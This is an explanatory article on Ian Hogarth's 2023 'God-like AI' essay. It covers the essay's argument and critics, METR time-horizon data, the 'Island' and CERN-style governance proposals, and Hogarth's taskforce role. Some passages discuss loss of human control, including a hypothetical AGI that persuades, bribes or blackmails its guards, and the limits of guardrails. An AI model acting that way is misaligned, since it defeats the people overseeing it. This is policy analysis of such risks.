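# Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

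## What did Hogarth warn of, and why did he call it "God-like AI"?

The British investor Ian Hogarth published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023. He warned that a few private companies were competing to build machines more capable than people without knowing how to keep them safe, and that nobody outside the companies had a say. He wanted the competition to slow and proposed confining the most dangerous research to what he called "the Island". Two months later he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce, and that autumn people used the phrase "God-like AI" again when arguing over the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

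Hogarth feared that companies would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone had solved alignment, and that this would put the whole human species at risk. AGI usually means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary and part of the dispute over the essay depends on which one is used. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

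### An investor's change of mood

Hogarth knew the industry from the inside. He studied AI at Cambridge and in 2007 founded Songkick, a concert-discovery service, with Pete Smith and Michelle You. Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, profiled him as one of the world's biggest individual backers of AI start-ups. By then he had invested in about 40 companies, usually £5,000 to £10,000 at a time. He was fairly optimistic about the technology, telling Thornhill that machine learning could turn out very badly or very well and that people who understood it ought to push hard for the good outcomes. By 2023 he had invested in more than 50 AI companies and was a co-author of the annual State of AI Report, a survey of the field.

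The essay came out when AI was drawing unusual public attention. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, then drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

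Hogarth's essay followed about three weeks later, and Longreads had recommended it by 14 April. He shared the signatories' central complaint that the laboratories were in a race, but his remedy was looser. He urged companies to spend more on alignment, collaborate where they now competed, and accept some government oversight.

### The argument, step by step

The essay grew out of a conversation with a machine-learning researcher, who told Hogarth that AGI was possible "from now onwards", as Al-Sibai reported in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*. Hogarth asked whether someone who believed that ought to warn people. To Hogarth, the researcher seemed troubled by the responsibility but carried along by the pace of the work. Hogarth's shock turned to anger when he thought of his four-year-old son.

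The reports of the essay allow a reconstruction of the reasoning in seven steps, which differ a good deal in kind.

1. A small group of companies is trying to build AGI. This is a statement of fact, and a sound one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most work of economic value, and Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, noted that many researchers treat it as an explicit or implicit goal, even where people at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term.

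2. They may succeed soon. This is a forecast, and Hogarth hedged it. He said that the researcher's view was not universal and that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more.

3. Nobody yet knows how to build such a machine safely. As a description of the state of alignment research in 2023 this is factual.

4. Without that knowledge, the machine could escape human control and make humanity obsolete or destroy it. This is again a forecast, and much the heaviest in the essay.

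5. Competition pushes the companies on regardless. This is a causal claim about how firms behave. Hogarth could observe that the contest had sped up; that no firm would hold back on its own was an inference.

6. It is wrong for a few private companies to take decisions that could affect every life on Earth without democratic oversight. This is a value judgement, and the one Hogarth expressed with most heat.

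7. So the race must slow. This is a recommendation, and it needs both the forecasts and the value judgement behind it.

Hogarth illustrated the danger with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Longreads reproduced. Russell imagined the United Nations asking an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that careless instructions are risky, so it insists on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish. The AGI devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The people who wrote the objective die because they left something out and the AGI was powerful enough to make that omission fatal, even though it never malfunctioned or rebelled.

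Hogarth acknowledged a second path to disaster, in which AI harms particular groups of people, and said this was already happening. But the essay is mostly about the first path.

A reader can accept some steps of the argument and reject others. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years off, or that Russell's catalyst is far-fetched, may still agree that private firms should not settle such matters alone, because that judgement depends on how large the decision is and who makes it. The demand to slow down depends more on the forecasts. If advanced AI is safe, or very distant, delay gives up large benefits for little gain. Hogarth answered that the nature of the technology makes its arrival exceptionally hard to predict, so waiting for certainty could mean waiting too long. The force of this precautionary argument depends on how seriously one takes the fourth step, which had the least evidence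 behind it.

Hogarth wrote that the race would probably continue despite his advice, and that it would likely take a catastrophic misuse of AI to make the public and governments pay attention. In May 2023 he discussed the subject at length in Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth*. According to Novara Media's summary, he was gravely worried about a machine that could increase its own intelligence, a prospect that political elites had so far ignored.

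### What the phrase adds, and what it blurs

Hogarth used the term "God-like AI" because, he wrote, a three-letter acronym did not capture the enormity of AGI. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He said no such machine existed yet.

This goes well beyond the ordinary sense of AGI, which is a machine as good as a human at roughly everything. Hogarth's machine surpasses people, improves without their help and has power over the physical world. In 1964 the statistician I. J. Good had already defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes and re-examines the passage. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual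 activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's version separates several things that "God-like AI" combines. A machine might match people without ever improving itself, or improve itself and still do as its owners ask. It might also be brilliant but able to act only through people who can refuse. Hogarth's phrase covers everything from human-level ability to uncontrollable power, so a reader who accepts the first can come to accept the second without noticing the stages between them. Marcellus' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an investment firm's digest of the essay, skips those stages when it describes AGI as something that "can be simply thought of as God-like AI". It then quotes Hogarth's definition of AGI as a system that can generate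 new scientific knowledge and perform any task humans can, which fits a very versatile scientist better than a god.

The difference between AGI and God-like AI matters more now than it did in 2023. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), a hostile account, records that Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI greeted the release of the model GPT-6 Astra by saying that the age of AGI had begun. If AGI is defined by economically valuable work, their claim is debatable. But if AGI meant the same thing as God-like AI, they would have been announcing that a force beyond human control was on sale to the public.

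Some critics doubt that AI could be as powerful as "God-like" implies. The engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), argued in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that intelligence is currently the bottleneck for only a few things. A chip takes three months to make, suppliers ship the wrong part, and a cargo boat from China takes three weeks regardless of how intelligent the recipient is. This is a good argument against omnipotence and very sudden change, but a weaker one against Hogarth's warning, since a system can do irreversible harm without being omnipotent.

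The more common complaint is that such language is advertising. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observed that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn about. In passages excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argued that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and concede the future to a small group of technologists. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine to rival human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that stories about the future of complex technologies tend to blur hype and reality, and that a goal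 nobody can define makes this worse.

O'Sullivan's criticism only partly fits Hogarth. He held stakes in dozens of AI companies, so he had something to gain if the public came to think of AI as immensely powerful. But he called for democratic oversight of the companies building it, which is the opposite of the conclusion O'Sullivan attacks, that the public should trust them with so great a burden. Hogarth would reply to the charge of hype that "AGI" sounds like a product category, and that readers who see only the acronym will not grasp that some of the people pursuing it think it could end human life.

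The reply is a good argument against the acronym, but it does not show that the replacement had to be a religious word. A few weeks earlier, the signatories of the pause letter had expressed much the same alarm in plain terms, writing of digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Unlike that description of the feared property, "God-like" expresses a feeling about it, which spreads further and is easier to mock.

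### The forecasts against the record of late 2026

Hogarth gave no date for AGI, so nobody can say whether he was right about when it will arrive. The measurements mostly support the view that he was reasonable in 2023 to take short timetables seriously.

The best-known ones come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, sets the models the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

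p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks that November and found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months, compared with the roughly seven months METR had found for 2019 to 2024.

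The estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying a horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

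An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do any eight-hour job. Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR likens the human times to those of a new hire who lacks context. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

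The size of the gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work is still disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central figure from OpenAI's data was about twelve minutes, 133 times shorter, and his figure from Google's data was about nine minutes. Critics have objected that the benchmark index he converts from may not be the ideal measure, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may simply be far ahead. Naam replies to both points in an addendum. Even if the objections are given generous weight, AGI as Hogarth defined it, able to perform any task that humans can, had not arrived.

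The development closest to Hogarth's fear of self-augmenting machines is AI that speeds up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

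Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Hogarth had complained in 2023 that a few companies were making decisions of this size with no oversight. By 2026 one of those companies had invited an outside body to examine it, but the public got the conclusions without much of the evidence.

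Hogarth's prediction that the race would continue has held, although in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading companies, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Hogarth's prediction that governments would act only after a catastrophe has held up poorly, because the British government set up a taskforce within months of the essay, without any such event, and put him in charge of it.

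Time horizons and research speed measure what models can do, but loss of control depends on whether people can still direct and stop them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings far more darkly. He wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building ever better AI systems, could be less than a year away, and that if it came that fast it would probably kill everyone. Getting from the measured doubling of pace to that outcome requires assuming that the speed-up carries over to open-ended research, that the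 resulting systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that nobody manages to stop them. The evidence on the first assumption is mixed, and the other two are still forecasts, as they were when Hogarth made them in 2023.

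## What was "the Island", and could it work?

Hogarth proposed moving the most dangerous AI research to a separate place. *Why Creating an 'Island' for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best* (2023), an unsigned and sceptical blog post, describes the Island as a metaphor for a place where developers could experiment with AGI under controlled, supervised conditions. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits Hogarth with proposing an AI project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

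AI developers would do the research, though reports of the essay don't specify whether companies would still employ them or who would supervise them. They would work in isolation, but the reports give neither a site nor a security standard. The Island would confine the research only if governments stopped it everywhere else. The reports don't specify how governments would do this, or what test a system would have to pass before anyone could release it.

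Readers disagreed about how radical Hogarth's proposals were. Rainer Kattel, in a tweet collected by the recommendation site upcarta, thought Hogarth had made a very convincing case for a "CERN for AI". Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #8*, called the essay's suggestions "standard incremental things", such as international coordination and democratic attention. That description fits coordination, but the Island is more radical because it would confine a whole line of research to a single permitted site.

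### Why laboratories race when neither wants to

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and A's score comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both laboratories prefer a joint slowdown, worth 6 to each, to a joint race, worth 3. But A does better by racing whether B slows (8 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how people who sincerely fear the outcome can keep working towards it.

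In this example, racing always adds 2 points to a laboratory's payoff, so a penalty must exceed 2 points to remove the incentive to race. With a penalty of 5, a laboratory that races alone gets 3 points, less than the 6 it would get by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets −2 by racing too and 1 by slowing down.

A shared project rewards restraint instead. Suppose membership adds 3 points, in computing power, colleagues and results, and a laboratory loses them if it races. Two members get 9 each. If one leaves to race, it gets 8 and the other gets 4, which is still more than the 3 the other would get if it left too.

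Both remedies depend on catching cheats. If q is the chance of detection and L is what a laboratory loses when caught, slowing down pays only when

q × L > 2

Inspectors must catch more than 40 per cent of cheats with the penalty of 5, and more than two thirds with the membership worth 3. If nobody can check, q is zero and racing is again the better choice, however large the penalty or the value of membership.

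Some company leaders have described preferences that would make a joint slowdown easier to sustain. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. If they mean what they say, they prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone, so the payoff for racing alone might be 5 rather than 8. Each would then slow if the other slowed and race only if the other raced. No punishment would be needed, but each side would still have to know what the other was doing.

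### CERN and its limits as a model

CERN's member countries pay for and jointly manage scientific instruments too expensive for most of them to build alone. Frontier AI is also expensive, and a joint project could spare rivals from duplicating one another's work.

Members of the Island would have more to gain by cheating than members of CERN do. CERN's physicists publish their results, and knowing the mass of the Higgs boson doesn't help a company make a product or an army make a weapon, so a country has little reason to run a rival collider in secret. Advanced AI has obvious commercial and military uses. It is also much easier to steal than a collider, because a trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy. Unlike CERN, the Island would therefore need to keep its work secret.

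People have used the label "CERN for AI" for both kinds of institution. Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted one in which data and knowledge flowed freely, according to *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of such proposals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European body with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Neither proposal resembles the Island, which would be the only permitted site.

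A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. The authority was never created. According to a review by the Institute for Law & AI, Daniel Dewey suggested a similar monopoly over hazardous AI but admitted that it might be politically intractable.

CERN can also be used to argue against alarm about AI. Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, reminded US senators that people had feared the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought that halting physics because of that fear would have been misguided. The comparison is imperfect because physicists could check the fear against a well-tested theory, and nobody has an equivalent for predicting what a large AI model will be able to do. Omaar still wanted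 policymakers to take the possibility seriously, and suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence to define AGI, test for it and prepare a response. That would help governments recognise AGI, but perhaps only after someone had built it, which is later than Hogarth wanted them to act.

### Fuller designs

The design closest to the Island came six months after the essay. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cited Hogarth among those calling for international bodies to govern AI, and proposed one facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who had earlier worked on policy at OpenAI, described a "CERN for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. It would grow from a small coalition into the leading developer. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wanted governments to prevent anyone from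 building AGI for now and to encourage controllable "Tool AI", rather than set up a joint AGI laboratory.

| | The Island | Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Brundage | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Developers; the rest is open in reports | All countries may join, but few people see the sensitive research | A growing group of companies and countries | Countries sign limits; no shared laboratory |
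| **Exclusivity** | Confines research on God-like AI | Sole legal developer above a computing limit | A large lead over others, with no monopoly at the start | Nobody builds AGI for now |
| **Security** | Controlled and supervised | No internet connection, vetted staff, separate teams | Highest grade of protection for model weights | Security features built into chips |
| **Enforcement** | Open in reports | Cloud companies refuse large training runs; export controls on chips | Incentives to join, plus a lead in computing power | Caps on computing, checked through the chip supply chain; liability |

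Hausenloy and colleagues added details missing from reports of the Island. They proposed controlling AI development through computing power, because chips are physical objects and large training runs need a great many of them. They suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, for any training run outside the consortium. Cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run and would have to refuse any above the limit. Scientists inside the consortium would face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and prison for leaking secrets. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them safe by design, and move to stronger ones only after succeeding. Without proof of safety, they would stop and wait. The consortium would first release narrow products, such as medical discoveries, and only after checking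 that they posed no safety risk.

Brundage wanted the coalition to work on security first, then safety, then capability. Its members would protect model weights from the most capable thieves before pooling their knowledge, since otherwise someone would steal whatever they achieved together. A comfortable lead would then let them take their time over safety. Unlike Hogarth, who wanted the race to slow, Brundage wanted the project to eventually take AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute versions of it around the world. He admitted that the idea lacked a detailed plan, particularly for giving companies and governments reasons to join.

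Aguirre would allow an AI system to be highly autonomous, very general or more intelligent than people, but not all three at once. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and developers whose systems came close to combining all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even without negligence. He thought that many of the dangers, including the concentration of power, would remain even if researchers solved alignment. If he is right, building AI in a secure laboratory is the wrong answer, because a system that worked as intended would still create those dangers.

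### Would rivals join?

Sarah O'Connor thought Hogarth's essay was naive about geopolitics. This is a serious criticism because, in the payoff table, a government that confines its own laboratories while a rival carries on gets the outcome worth 1.

Mowshowitz answered a version of the charge in the same month as the essay. China had just published draft rules for generative AI, and he took them as evidence that its government had its own reasons to go slowly and would be eager to negotiate. He conceded that the rules were mainly about ideological control. That weakens his inference a good deal, because a government can censor chatbots at home and still want the most powerful military AI it can get.

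Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, but they did sketch a way to start. The United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development could each impose a moratorium, then join their national bans in a treaty. Not every country would have to agree at once, but the leading countries would have to stop first. A country with a long lead risks less by pausing for talks than one whose rival is a few months behind.

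### Who would control it?

A body with the world's only permitted advanced AI would be extraordinarily powerful. According to the Institute for Law & AI's reviewers, a writer named Howard argued that central control over frontier AI would favour already powerful laboratories and malicious actors willing to steal models, with illiberal results. Defenders of a joint project can reply that a handful of companies already hold this power and that the public did not choose them. Brundage argued that because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, its developers should answer to all of humanity and share the benefits.

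That is a good reason to want public control, but security makes such control hard to exercise. Scientists who face prison for disclosing secrets can't easily warn the public about their director. Brundage saw the danger that national security agencies would capture the project, and wanted protection for whistleblowers, published rules on who may change an AI's goals, and the removal of leaders where necessary. His project would keep its weights secret but be open about its decisions. MAGIC has far fewer of these safeguards, and reports of the Island don't make clear whether it would have them.

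A monopoly could also be bad at the research. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and proposed a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Each extra laboratory adds another approach but also another target for theft.

### Could inspectors find secret work?

Few organisations can assemble enough chips, which gives inspectors a large advantage. Hausenloy and colleagues quoted an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a plan by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University that uses this advantage. Under it, only countries that accepted verification could import chips in large numbers, and one shared facility would train the frontier models.

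The advantage shrinks as programmers find ways to achieve the same abilities with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years a developer would need one thirty-second as much, so a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 to remain as strict. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that the limit would have to fall, but each reduction gives inspectors more organisations and harmless projects to check, while their best evidence gets worse.

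In an appendix on the Keep the Future Human website, Aguirre proposed chips that report their use directly to an international agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved. This would reveal more than inspecting a data centre. But it would not cover older chips that lack the feature, and governments would have to trust that no rival had tampered with the new ones.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

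Hausenloy and colleagues required proof of safety before stronger systems could be built, and Aguirre would let the agency raise his computing limit only if safety were shown to something like the level of proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argued that such proof was the only path to controllable AGI. It proposed secure hardware that permits a dangerous action, such as launching a nuclear weapon, only when precisely specified conditions hold. Human guards would not be enough, it argued, because an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

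*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a theorem about the limits of such checking. It concerns guardrails, which are programs that decide whether a computer may run each program an AI agent gives it. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The theorem is that no algorithm can be both, for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs defined by what the programs do, because it would have to determine whether every possible program belonged to the class, and no algorithm can do that. A blacklist can't even be sound, because the list is finite and the class is infinite.

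The theorem rules out a perfect inspector of all possible programs. An inspector could still block every dangerous program by also blocking many harmless ones. Engineers could also restrict themselves to designs simple enough to prove things about. MAGIC's scientists would take this second approach, though Hausenloy and colleagues admitted they had little empirical evidence for safer designs.

A proof also covers only the conditions that someone thought to write down, so a system can be proven to meet them all and still be dangerous. The catalyst in Stuart Russell's example met every condition set for it and was still deadly. If systems had to be proven safe in the everyday sense before leaving the Island, the most capable ones might never leave.

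### Bans and pauses proposed in 2026

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

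The Sanders and Casar bill resembles the Island proposal in what it forbids, but it makes no exception for a licensed site. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they wrote that no person or entity could develop superintelligence. Their definition sets a lower threshold than Hogarth's "God-like AI", since it covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the ordinary meaning of AGI. The sponsors would also have the United States seek international agreements to stop such work elsewhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

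*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) set out the kind of treaty that such a policy would need. Countries would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check one another's compliance. Scher and colleagues believed that this would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The 2025 version also listed drawbacks, which they thought were less bad than racing: the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

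The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not predict that it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the plan also calls for radical transparency and for spreading AI widely. In both respects, it is nearly the opposite of a sealed laboratory.

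Plan A does share the Island's purpose. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* likens it to an arms control deal that would let both countries work on safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Such a deal may be hardest at the start. As *Plan A by AI 2040* points out, a rising power cannot guarantee that it will keep its commitments in the future, and the AI tools that might later help enforce an agreement will still be weak when the two governments have to sign it.

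## How did the essay's author come to chair the government's AI taskforce?

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, committed £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, the month Hogarth's essay appeared. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data. The government wanted the Taskforce to work like the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, with a chair free to make decisions quickly.

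On 11 June Sky News reported that Hogarth was a leading candidate for the chair. In the report, which Newsio (2023) republished, a Whitehall source said he had become the front-runner in recent days, and a government insider warned that the appointment could still fall through. The UK government announced his appointment on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He took no pay for the role, in which he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

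### One body, four names

The government created the AI Safety Institute out of the Taskforce in November 2023, so Hogarth could not have become the institute's chair in June 2023, though people often write that he did. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Ian Hogarth* contains this mistake.

| Date | Name of the body | Hogarth's role |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | None |
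| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Chair |
| By September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Chair |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Chair |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (still AISI) | Chair |

The register of his interests, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), adds to the confusion by listing him as chair of the AI Safety Institute from 12 June 2023 and giving the Taskforce only as its former name. The date of the first renaming is also hard to establish, but the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that he already had the title of chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce when he gave evidence to the House of Lords on 12 September.

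Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The government presented it as an evolution of the Taskforce, and Hogarth agreed to stay on, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

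In July 2026 the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and set up a body called the AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. This taskforce, which is different from the one Hogarth joined in 2023, directs the government's overall AI strategy, including its use of AI for growth and public services.

### Did the essay get him the job?

The evidence that the essay led to Hogarth's appointment is mostly timing. In its announcement, the government praised his work on the State of AI Report, his record as an entrepreneur and his connections across the industry, but did not mention the essay. Sky News did not mention it either. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) described the essay and then the appointment, without claiming that one led to the other.

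Some readers immediately connected Hogarth's appointment with his essay. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced the new chair as the man behind the essay and said he seemed to take existential risk seriously. The writer had no link to Hogarth or the Taskforce, so the post is evidence of how people interested in AI safety received the news, but not of how ministers made the choice.

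The essay is unlikely to have led to the Taskforce's creation. The government announced £100 million for the Taskforce within days of the essay, which was probably too soon for the essay to have prompted it, and officials tied the Taskforce to computing money already announced in the budget. Sunak has since given a different account. Interviewed for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, he traced AISI's origins to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. If his memory is right, the heads of companies leading the race Hogarth wanted to slow did a good deal to persuade the government to act.

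The change in the Taskforce's purpose makes a better case for the essay's influence. In April the government spoke mainly of adopting safe AI models quickly and strengthening Britain's own capability, and Sunak spoke of jobs and growth. By 18 June the Taskforce was to lead "vital AI safety research" before an international summit. Hogarth then told potential recruits that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety. Having just written a widely read warning about AI, he was a more obvious choice for the job as described in June than as described in April.

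However, others were raising the same concern. Matt Clifford, who was advising on the Taskforce, had warned in early June about creating AI more intelligent than humans without knowing how to control it. Hogarth would also have been a plausible candidate without the essay, because few people knew as many AI founders. The essay probably helped by showing ministers what he thought, and it clearly did not disqualify him. None of these accounts quotes a minister or official crediting the essay with the appointment.

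### What he sold and what he kept

Hogarth's investments were both a qualification for the job and a conflict of interest. The department's most senior civil servant agreed safeguards with him. They judged that four of his holdings, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. The register records what happened to these holdings.

- He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at what they had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever their value on the day of the sale.
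- He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it.
- He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although it was outside the Taskforce's scope.

Fixing the price at its June 2023 level kept Hogarth from profiting from his own decisions, since a chair can influence what AI companies are worth. Had he sold later at the market price, he would have gained from any rise that followed those decisions, and he would have had a reason to delay the sale.

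The sale also cost him a great deal. The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth £10,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, before any dilution from new share issues. The size of Hogarth's stake is not public. He called the sale "expensive" and said that, with a mortgage, he had not found it a trivial decision.

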